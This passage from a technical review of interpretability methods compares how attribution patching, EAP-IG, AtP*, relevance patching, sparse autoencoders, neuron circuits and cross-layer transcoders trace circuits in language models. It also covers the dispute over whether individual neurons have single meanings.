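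EAP-IG scores are better than EAP scores on some measures but not others. Their correlation with the exact effects was above 0.8 on every task, and higher than that of EAP. But their total error was not consistently smaller, and EAP came closer to the exact ranking of all edges. EAP-IG ranked edges better mainly among the top 50 or so, which matter most for a small circuit. On the indirect-object task with logit difference, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

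Later results also suggest that the scores are still inaccurate. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, replaced the usual greedy choice of edges with an optimiser that finds the connected circuit with the highest total EAP-IG score. The totals rose significantly but faithfulness hardly improved, and the team concluded that the scores do not fully reflect how much each edge matters. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, used EAP-IG with five steps on a copy of GPT-2 small that had been trained further. On the indirect-object task, 1,000 edges were enough for 85 per cent faithfulness, but reaching 95 per cent took 16,000, about half the graph. Some of the extra edges may have small real effects, while others may be included only because the method ranked important edges below them.

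### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for false negatives, nodes with a large effect but a small estimate, in models of up to 12 billion parameters. They found two main causes and developed a method, AtP\*, that includes a fix for each.

The first cause is saturation in the attention softmax. If only one key changes, the attention weight on its position follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the head's score for a position is 7 relative to the others, which gives an attention weight of 0.999. If the counterfactual key lowers the score by 10, the weight drops to 0.047. The slope at the starting point is 0.0009, so the linear estimate of the drop is about 0.009, roughly a hundredth of the true drop.

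AtP\* therefore recomputes the softmax and applies the linear estimate only to what comes after it. For a query or key, the estimated effect is

Σⱼ (A′ⱼ − Aⱼ) · ∂M/∂Aⱼ

where A is the attention pattern on the original prompt and A′ the pattern after replacing that one query or key. For queries this takes little more than combining the stored queries from the counterfactual prompt with the stored keys from the original. Keys are harder, because one key affects the pattern at every later position. A simple implementation would need a number of operations that grows with the cube of the prompt length, but Kramár and colleagues found one that grows with the square, like attention itself. The correction for all queries and keys together costs less than two forward passes.

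The other cause is cancellation, which happens when a node raises the output directly but lowers it through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the linear estimate gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

To make such accidents less likely, AtP\* uses GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for every layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output as if the output were frozen at its original value. It then adds up the absolute estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one, because a node gets no estimate when its own layer is blocked. Suppose the model in the example has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate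 of 1.00, blocking the node's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other 22 gives 0.01. The score is 1.22/23, or about 0.05. This is only half the true effect, but the node is much less likely to be missed. Because the absolute values discard the sign, a GradDrop score is more useful for choosing which nodes to examine than for describing what they do.

For most users, the attention repair is a better use of compute than GradDrop, which needs as many backward passes as the model has layers, or about half as many if intermediate results are reused. The evidence for GradDrop is also thinner. In a test on recalling which country a city is in, it corrected the estimates for three neurons whose effects attribution patching had badly underestimated. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which fits the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancel,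 but the third had no direct effect. Cancellation also varies between prompts, so averaging over many prompt pairs already removes part of the problem.

### Relevance patching

RelP, short for relevance patching, takes a different approach. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula of attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient ρ:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ρ

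The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method from 2015 for explaining which pixels led an image classifier to its decision. The method distributes the output value backwards, layer by layer, among the units that contributed to it. Its central principle, conservation, is that the shares in each layer should add up to the same total. Ordinary gradients break this principle at nonlinear steps, so researchers worked out a separate rule for each kind of step.

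| Operation | Rule | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | LN-rule | Treat the divisor as a constant |
| Activation function (GELU or SiLU) | Identity-rule | Write the output as the input times a factor, and treat the factor as a constant |
| Linear step | 0-rule | Use the ordinary gradient |
| Attention | AH-rule | Treat the attention pattern as a constant |
| Product of two activations | Half-rule | Halve the gradient |

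GELU and SiLU are smooth activation functions similar to ReLU. The rules don't change the forward pass, so the model's output stays the same. In code, they turn off gradient computation for certain quantities.

The saturation example shows why a constant factor can work better than a gradient. At v = 3, min(v, 1) equals v × 1/3. Treating 1/3 as a constant gives an estimated drop of 3 × 1/3 = 1 when v is set to zero, which is correct and needs no averaging. The constant factor follows the straight line from the origin to the current point, so it is exact for a counterfactual value of zero. The gradient follows the tangent at v = 3, which is flat, so it predicts no effect. That prediction would be correct if the counterfactual value were 2, but the constant factor would then give (3 − 2) × 1/3, or about 0.33. The rules therefore replace one linear approximation with another, and which is closer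 depends on the counterfactual.

The half-rule applies to newer models in which each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, both computed from the stream. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the activation is 6. The gradient with respect to the first number is 3, so its contribution is 2 × 3 = 6. The second number also contributes 6, which brings the total to 12, twice the activation. Halving the gradients reduces each contribution to 3, so they add up to the correct total of 6.

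Versions of RelP differ in how they handle attention. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the AH-rule but did not use it in their experiments, so their gradients still pass through the softmax. Arora and colleagues, who developed the method at the same time, treat the attention pattern as a constant, along with the normalisation divisor and the activation factor, and they also use the half-rule. With a constant pattern, the score omits any effect a node has by changing where a later head attends, which is mainly how the S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small act. AtP\* uses extra computation to measure this effect more accurately, so it and the constant-pattern version of RelP can give the same head very different scores.

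RelP takes as much compute as plain attribution patching. Arora and colleagues compared it with integrated gradients on node activations and found that RelP gave better circuits in almost all settings, using one backward pass instead of ten. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, who also used ten steps for integrated gradients, found the two methods about equally faithful on learned features in a much smaller model.

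They also measured how closely the estimates from attribution patching and RelP match exact patching. On 100 prompt pairs from the indirect-object task, they patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and correlated the effects with each method's estimates. The table lists the correlations for four of their eight models, rounded to two decimals, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

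| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.75 / 0.97 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 / 0.96 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.74 / 0.85 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.39 / 0.77 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.23 / 0.55 |

RelP had a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, attribution patching was no better than chance. Both methods did much worse on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, but a single model of that size can't show whether size is the reason. The experiment used whole layer outputs as nodes, so it does not show how accurate RelP is for single edges or neurons.

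### Checking the estimate

An estimate that is good on one model or task may not be good on another, but it takes little compute to check one by patching a sample of edges exactly and comparing the measured effects with the scores. For GPT-2 small, patching 500 edges takes 500 forward passes per prompt pair, about 1.5 per cent of the number needed to patch every edge. The sample should include some low-scoring edges, because patching only the highest-scoring ones reveals false positives but not false negatives.

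Kramár and colleagues suggest a more systematic version. After patching the top nodes one by one, they patch random subsets of the remaining nodes. For each of these nodes, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of the subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on how large any missed effect is likely to be. The limit assumes that the effects of the nodes in a subset roughly add up, so strong interactions between nodes can make it unreliable.

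Correlation doesn't show whether scores are the right size, since it stays at 1 even if every score is ten times too large. The slope helps to check this, but noise in the scores also lowers it. On the Python documentation task, Syed and colleagues found that the scores explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the exact effects, with a slope of 0.531. They concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But 27 per cent corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and two sets of numbers with that correlation and equal spread would also have a slope of 0.52. The result is therefore good evidence that the scores are noisy, but weak evidence that they are consistently too large. Signs are also worth checking, because Nikankin and colleagues found that 6.5 to 9.1 per cent of EAP-IG scores changed sign between samples of the same task.

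An estimate that matched single-edge patching perfectly would still be zero for redundant inputs, as in the earlier max(a, b) example, because patching itself measures zero there. A closer match also doesn't always lead to a better circuit. When GPT-2 small had to name the category of an object, EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, but neither circuit built from exact effects did. Hanna and colleagues warn that EAP-IG may have done so by leaving out heads that work against the right answer.

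The finished circuit therefore has to be tested separately, and sometimes it fails. Rai and colleagues, studying how models close brackets in code, first tried EAP and similar approximations, but report that none produced a reasonably faithful circuit. They switched to exact patching of attention heads, one token position at a time, and kept all the MLPs in the circuit. On prompts that need three closing brackets, reaching a faithfulness of at least 0.9 took 5 heads in CodeLlama-7b and 6,748 in GPT-2 large, counting each head separately at each position.

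They give no figures for the failed attempts, so the cause is unclear. The linear estimate may have been poor, but the count for GPT-2 large suggests that in some of these models the behaviour may instead be spread over so many components that no small circuit would be faithful, however accurate the scores. Patching a sample of edges would separate the two explanations. The measured effects would disagree with the scores if the estimate was poor, whereas many small effects that match the scores would indicate that the behaviour has no sparse circuit.

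## Choosing the nodes: components, neurons or learned features

Whether a behaviour has a small circuit depends partly on what counts as a node. Rai and colleagues' count of 6,748 for GPT-2 large, for example, would have been different if they had not treated each head at each token position as a separate node. The table compares the usual candidates at one token position in Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer language model from Meta.

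| Node | Candidates | Extra training | A small circuit requires that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole heads and MLPs | 1,056 | None | each head or MLP has one role in the behaviour |
| Neurons | 458,752 | None | the computation lines up with a few neurons |
| Learned features of the MLP outputs | 1,048,576 | One sparse model per layer | the features match what later layers use |

Researchers choose the number of learned features. The table is based on eight features for each dimension of the residual stream, the ratio Arora and colleagues used.

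Attention heads and MLPs are the easiest nodes to work with, because there are only about a thousand of them and a researcher can patch each one exactly. But one component can do several things. The S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small pass on both the repeated name's position and its identity, and a graph that treats each head as one node can't separate the two signals. An MLP node is coarser still, representing 14,336 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

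Finer nodes can separate such signals, but the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. At a single position, Llama 3.1 8B has about half a million possible edges between heads and MLPs, and about 100 billion between neurons. Researchers who use fine nodes therefore usually score the nodes first, then score only the edges between the highest-scoring ones.

### Sparse autoencoders

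A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction belongs to one learned feature. The encoder takes a vector x, such as the output of an MLP, and computes an activation for every feature:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results:

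x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, and b_pre and b_enc are constant offsets. Whatever the decoder fails to reproduce is the error, ε = x − x̂. Researchers train the SAE on activations from a large amount of text. In the classic version, they minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises the error and the second penalises activity, so the SAE learns to use few features on each input. A higher λ means fewer active features and a larger error. The directions have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. Other versions limit the number of active features directly.

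The ReLU in the encoder lets an SAE recover more features than the vector has dimensions. Suppose two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so that the activation is h = f₁ − f₂. If f₁ is 3 and f₂ is 0, then h is 3, and ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) correctly give 3 and 0. If f₁ is 3 and f₂ is 2, then h is 1 and the same readout gives 1 and 0, so the method works only if the two features are rarely active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) reports that, for two such features, any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while with a ReLU the unexplained share shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer.

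In a toy example, researchers can compare the recovered features with the true ones. Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers judge an SAE indirectly, for instance by how well a short description predicts when a feature is active. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several of these tests. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the features.

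### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when an SAE represents one concept with several narrower features. A small SAE might have one feature for punctuation, while a larger one might have separate features for commas, full stops and brackets. Both are valid, but the choice of SAE affects which nodes end up in a circuit, even when the network is the same. Suppose a concept adds 0.6 to the logit difference whenever it occurs, and a larger SAE splits it into six features, each active on a sixth of the prompts. Averaged over all prompts, each of the six scores 0.1, so a threshold of 0.2 would drop them all but keep the small SAE's single feature.

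In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive on some inputs where it should be active, because a more specific feature has taken over its contribution. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activation on the word "short" is s + w, where s is a direction for words beginning with S and w is a direction for this particular word. These are perpendicular unit vectors. An SAE with one feature for each direction would activate both at 1, for a penalty of 2λ. But it could instead learn a single feature for "short" that points along (s + w)/√2. An activation of √2 would also reproduce the vector exactly, for a penalty of about 1.41λ.

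The encoder can easily produce this pattern. If the general feature reads in the direction s − w, its activation is 1 on other words with S and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". A graph traced on a prompt with "short" would then have no node for the first letter, even if the model uses that information. Someone who had named the general feature from other words would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it. The feature for "short" carries both the word and its first letter. Arora and colleagues count splitting and absorption among the reasons why learned features, which were meant to solve the problem of polysemantic neurons, can also be polysemantic.

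### Sparse Feature Circuits

Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built one of the first complete pipelines for tracing circuits over SAE features. It works roughly as follows:

1. Train SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream.
2. Run the model on a prompt and write each of these vectors as its active features plus the error.
3. Estimate the effect of every feature and every error on the metric, using gradients.
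4. Keep the nodes whose scores exceed a threshold, then score the edges between them.
5. Set everything outside the circuit to its mean and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

The error must be included because the features alone don't add up to the original vector. With the error, the sum is exact and the rewritten model gives the same output as the original. Marks and colleagues therefore treat each error as a node, which can enter the circuit like any feature. But an error node has no description and may contain many unrelated things. If a circuit works only with its error nodes, part of the computation remains unexplained. Leaving out errors in the residual stream is especially risky because the residual stream carries the contributions of all earlier layers.

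Their main test was subject-verb agreement, in four versions. In each, the counterfactual prompt changes the number of the noun that determines the verb.

| Structure | Prompt | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | "The parents" | are | is |
| Inside a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers" | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers like" | does | do |
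| Across a prepositional phrase | "The secretaries near the cars" | have | has |

Marks and colleagues found that circuits of SAE features were much smaller than circuits of neurons on subject-verb agreement tasks, which are harder when another noun stands between the subject and the verb. This seemed to confirm that neurons were the wrong nodes, but Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons measured the "neurons" after the MLP's output matrix, where there are no longer any individual neurons.

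### Where to measure inside the MLP

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and the output matrix gives it an output direction of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so it adds (1, 1, 1, 1) to the stream. The neuron's contribution is a single number until the matrix spreads it over four coordinates, each of which also contains contributions from every other active neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, the contribution is spread over 4,096 coordinates.

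The coordinates of the output also have no special status. Rotating the axes of the residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it gives a model that computes the same function with different coordinates. This doesn't work for the neurons, because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating that back gives (1, −1). Because the result depends on the axes, training may line up useful computations with individual neurons. Such coordinates are called a privileged basis, and Arora and colleagues suggest that this is why circuits look sparser in the neuron basis.

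They tested this on the four agreement tasks with Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they scored nodes on 300 pairs of prompts and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They then tested the circuit on 40 other pairs by setting all other nodes of the same kind to their means. Faithfulness was the share of the logit difference that remained, on a scale where ablating every candidate node gives 0 and the intact model gives 1. They also ablated the circuit itself, which should reduce this share to 0.

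With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. When Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, which closed the remaining gap to SAE features on MLP outputs. They report supporting results for two Gemma 2 models. Neuron circuits were also the smallest when the scoring used only the original prompts and replaced the counterfactual activations with zero. Scoring without counterfactuals matters in practice because, for many interesting behaviours, nobody knows how to write matched pairs.

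The comparison with SAEs may understate how well neurons do, because Arora and colleagues allowed error nodes into the SAE circuits whenever their scores were high enough, as Marks and colleagues do by default. Each error node counts as a single node, although it holds a vector of 4,096 numbers. But Arora and colleagues tested only one family of SAEs on Llama, and a better SAE might need fewer features. Their result shows that neurons can match the learned features now in use, but not whether some other set of features would be sparser than both.

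The attention heads ran normally in this test, so the 200 neurons account only for the MLPs' part in the behaviour. The scores also reflect only what differs between the paired prompts, which here is whether one noun is singular or plural.

Even a small set of neurons can have very many connections. In a separate experiment, Arora and colleagues pruned the edges between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. Their best method reached a faithfulness of over 80 per cent with about 100,000 edges. No one can read a graph of that size, and they acknowledge that even a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They propose grouping neurons with similar roles and improving the automatic descriptions of what neurons respond to.

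Even so, neurons are a sensible first choice for tracing a new circuit in the MLPs. They need no extra training, introduce no reconstruction error and are available at every stage of the model's training, whereas an SAE has to fit the version of the model under study. Arora and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a new kind of learned feature should compare it with neuron activations, measured before the MLP's output matrix.

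### Changing the network or splitting its weights

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are sparse from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most of the weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the trained model for one simple task at a time, leaving only the parts needed for that task. Such a model has sparse edges as well as sparse nodes, which addresses the problem of the 100,000 edges.

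At a given size, a model with more zero weights is less capable, although larger models improve the trade-off. A circuit in a weight-sparse model also shows just one way of doing a task, and an ordinary model may do it differently. Arora and colleagues suspect that ordinary models are becoming sparser for other reasons. Many now use mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only a few of many separate MLPs. The researchers think that newer MLPs with a multiplicative gate may also hold more features without losing sparsity.

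Parameter decomposition leaves the model unchanged and uses pieces of its weights as the units. It writes the weights as a sum of simpler components, W = W₁ + W₂ + …, and looks for a split in which only a few components matter on any one input. Each component describes part of the operation that the network performs on its activations. This is closer to what a circuit is supposed to explain than the activation patterns that SAE features describe. However, finding the components also requires a separate search, and someone still has to check that they play distinct roles in the network.

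### The dispute over single-meaning neurons

The results on agreement show that a few neurons can be enough for a behaviour, but they don't show that each neuron has one meaning. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes that claim in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026). He also helped describe the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

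Cammarata now thinks they misread this neuron, and that it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that it responds to pointed flames and foxes' faces, and that round shapes inhibit it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

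He argues more broadly that neurons acquire several meanings by generalising from one to the next, which he calls recursive generalisation. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" as well, and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could take it for a mixture of unrelated things. If superposition were responsible, there would be no such chain, since the network would combine concepts simply because they rarely occur together.

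To test this, Cammarata trained new versions of InceptionV1. He could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer, but 99 to 100 per cent of those in a version with a better architecture and the same size and training data. He also varied the network's size by a factor of 300. He reports that neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several. If lack of room forced unrelated concepts together, these versions should have had the most mixed neurons. This is a good argument against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's mixed neurons, though it relies on his own judgement of what is easy to interpret, and a language model may have far more concepts to store.

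For language models, his main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. In such models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts the two sides separately as "poles". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

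Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK. Several of the examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His objection is hard to dismiss, because almost any group of inputs will fit a broad enough description. Broad descriptions are also less useful. "V shapes" fits both cats and cars, but someone who knows only that label would have trouble predicting how strongly the neuron responds to a given photograph.

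The definition also affects how much progress the new figures represent. In the 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started, GPT-4 gave good explanations for only 1.7 per cent of GPT-2's neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. The two figures measure different things, since a neuron can have one main meaning even if no short description predicts its activation well. The newsletter thezvi makes the same point about the supposed jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent.

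A stricter test is to predict a neuron's activation on new text from its description alone, and to do the same for random directions. If the predictions were as accurate for random directions, the descriptions would reflect the describer's ingenuity more than any property of neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) include both kinds of test and conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. They also describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second use for tornadoes, and researchers might disagree about whether it has one meaning or two. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent confirmation.

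### Naming a neuron and explaining a behaviour

Even if Nanda is wrong and nearly every neuron has one meaning, a behaviour could still depend on thousands of neurons. Conversely, suppose a neuron responds to both plural subjects and Korean text. On English prompts about agreement, the second meaning never comes up, so the neuron works well as a detector of plurals. A circuit of 200 such neurons could be faithful on those prompts although none of the neurons has a single meaning. The agreement results are therefore compatible with superposition, and the audit of Qwen3-32B doesn't show that circuits are small.

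Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and their method found 257 neurons with high scores. From these they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups matched those in an earlier study of Claude that used learned features as nodes. But the group names are approximate. For one of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group, the description refers mainly to Houston.

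To check the names, they multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's new answer. For five of the six groups, the top answer changed in line with the group's name. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. The top answer did not change for the group representing the general concept of a state. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

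This is good evidence that the 23 named neurons influence the answer in the expected way. It doesn't show that they are sufficient, because the other 234 neurons in the circuit and the rest of the model were still active during the test. The researchers chose the 23 because their descriptions were meaningful, so the readable diagram covers only the 9 per cent of the circuit that was easiest to name.

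Descriptions of single neurons can also miss what several neurons do together. Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that understanding part of what a neuron does is much easier than guaranteeing a complete explanation. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something quite different when another particular neuron is also active. Similarly, a name based on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly may not fit a prompt where the neuron is barely active.

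To find out how common small groups of neurons are, researchers have to look at many behaviours, including ones they didn't choose in advance. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes such a search in Llama 3.1 8B, which found thousands of groups for behaviours ranging from grammatical agreement and fixed phrases to copying and arithmetic. On 10.3 per cent of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer. The true share could be higher, because the method may have missed groups on the other prompts. But passing within one layer is easier than accounting for a behaviour from input to output. The search also found small groups for agreement, the standard test for these methods, so 200 neurons may well not be enough for a less regular behaviour.

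## Building a graph whose edges add up exactly

The estimates in the previous sections give each edge a score, but the scores of a node's incoming edges need not add up to its actual input. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic presented a method for building a graph that rewrites the model for a single prompt so that the edges into a node sum exactly to its pre-activation. This only works if no nonlinear step remains between one node and the next, and the MLP is the hardest such step to remove.

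### Why an MLP has no fixed feature-to-feature weight

Suppose one SAE feature, p, represents part of an MLP's input and another, q, represents part of its output. The effect of p on q passes through the neurons in between, each with its own nonlinearity. In a made-up example with two ReLU neurons, p raises the pre-activation of both by 1. The first neuron raises q by 1 for each unit of its activation, and the second lowers q by 1. The effect of p on q depends on how the rest of the prompt affects the two neurons.

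| Neurons active, with or without p | Effect of p on q |
|---|---|
| Only the first | +1 |
| Only the second | −1 |
| Both | 0 |
| Neither | 0 |

A patching experiment measures the effect correctly for one prompt, but no single weight is correct for every prompt, and an average would hide the change of sign. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a Polish-surname feature that matters for a later feature on one input. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. We can list every case for two neurons, but an SAE feature is typically a combination of very many neurons.

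### Transcoders

A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the whole MLP. It has the same parts as an SAE, but where an SAE reproduces its own input, a transcoder takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises the same kind of loss as for an SAE, but the error is now the gap to the MLP's output:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

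Each feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation zᵢ. If feature j belongs to the transcoder of a later layer, the direct contribution of i to the pre-activation of j at the same token position is

zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

if we treat normalisation as a constant. The dot product is a virtual weight, like those between neurons, so it is fixed after training and only the activation zᵢ depends on the prompt. A transcoder still contains a ReLU, but this acts inside each node, so the direct connection between two nodes is linear.

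Dunefsky and colleagues used these fixed weights to interpret features without looking at any text. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, they multiplied the encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggested that the feature detects surnames, mainly Polish ones. They also compared 50 random transcoder features with 50 random SAE features from a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which type each one was. They saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. The difference is too small to favour either type, but there is no sign that transcoder features are harder to interpret.

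However, a fixed weight describes the transcoder, and it describes the MLP only as well as the transcoder imitates it. Many fixed weights also have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues checked connections on about 150 million tokens and found that even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together, which they call interference. Weighting each connection by how strongly the two features are active together removes many of the meaningless ones, but also gives high scores to some connections whose underlying weight is tiny.

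### Cross-layer transcoders

Models often amplify the same information over several layers. If each layer has a separate transcoder, each of those layers has its own feature for that information. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built this way contained a path of seven Copenhagen features.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, whose features take their input from one layer but contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In the Copenhagen example, the chain collapsed into features in layer 1. If xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, the activations of that layer's features are

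aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The CLT then reconstructs the MLP output yˡ from the features of layer l and all earlier layers k:

ŷˡ = Σₖ W_decᵏ→ˡ aᵏ, for k from 1 to l

A feature in layer 1 of a 17-layer CLT thus has 17 decoder vectors, one for each MLP output it contributes to. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

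reconstruction loss = Σₗ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖²

sparsity loss = λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,iˡ‖ · aᵢˡ)

‖W_dec,iˡ‖ is the length of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end. The researchers choose the constants λ and c. Including the length serves the same purpose as fixing the length of an SAE's directions. The function tanh rises steadily at first and then levels off at 1, so activating a feature adds to the penalty, but increasing an already strong activation adds almost nothing.

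The team trained CLTs of different sizes on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The table describes the largest CLT for each model.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
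| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |

The CLT for Haiku has three times as many features and more than twice as many active on each token, yet its error is almost twice as large. Its features therefore don't account for more than a fifth of what Haiku's MLPs do. CLTs for some open models have similar gaps. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper on a software library for training CLTs, reports that its CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explain 70 to 80 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs.

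The extra decoders make CLTs take more compute to train. In a model with n layers, a CLT has about n/2 times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, would take about 210 hours on one H100, a processor common in AI data centres. Training one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version would take an estimated 3,844 hours. They find that CLTs still use compute at least as efficiently as per-layer transcoders overall, because a CLT needs fewer features for the same performance, but they consider per-layer transcoders and even plain neurons workable alternatives.

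Merging repeated features also changes the causal structure. If the original model passes information about Copenhagen from layer to layer, a CLT that writes to all those layers at once produces the same outputs through different steps. Features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other in the per-layer graph, but this interaction doesn't appear in the CLT graph. The shorter path is easier to read, but per-layer transcoders may be better for finding which layers perform the computation.

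### Running the model on features alone

A trained CLT can replace all the MLPs at once, producing what Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model. This model computes attention patterns and normalisation as usual, but every MLP output comes from the CLT's features.

With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts. The researchers drew these prompts at random from the non-book parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, and kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with a confidence below 80 per cent. This removed easy tokens, on which the two models would probably have agreed more often, and every case where the original was wrong, so the match on ordinary text could be quite different. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the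 figure as about 50 per cent of prompts from the Pile, which makes it sound more general than it is.

An error of 11.5 per cent can lead to this many mismatches because errors compound across layers. The CLT learned from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model its input already contains the errors of earlier layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore distinguishes reconstruction from replacement. Reconstruction measures how closely a transcoder's output matches the MLP's, while replacement is a harder test that measures how closely the whole altered model matches the original. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), an image model stayed close to its original performance when CLTs replaced only late MLPs, but got worse when CLTs replaced the MLPs in all layers at all image positions.

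### The local replacement model

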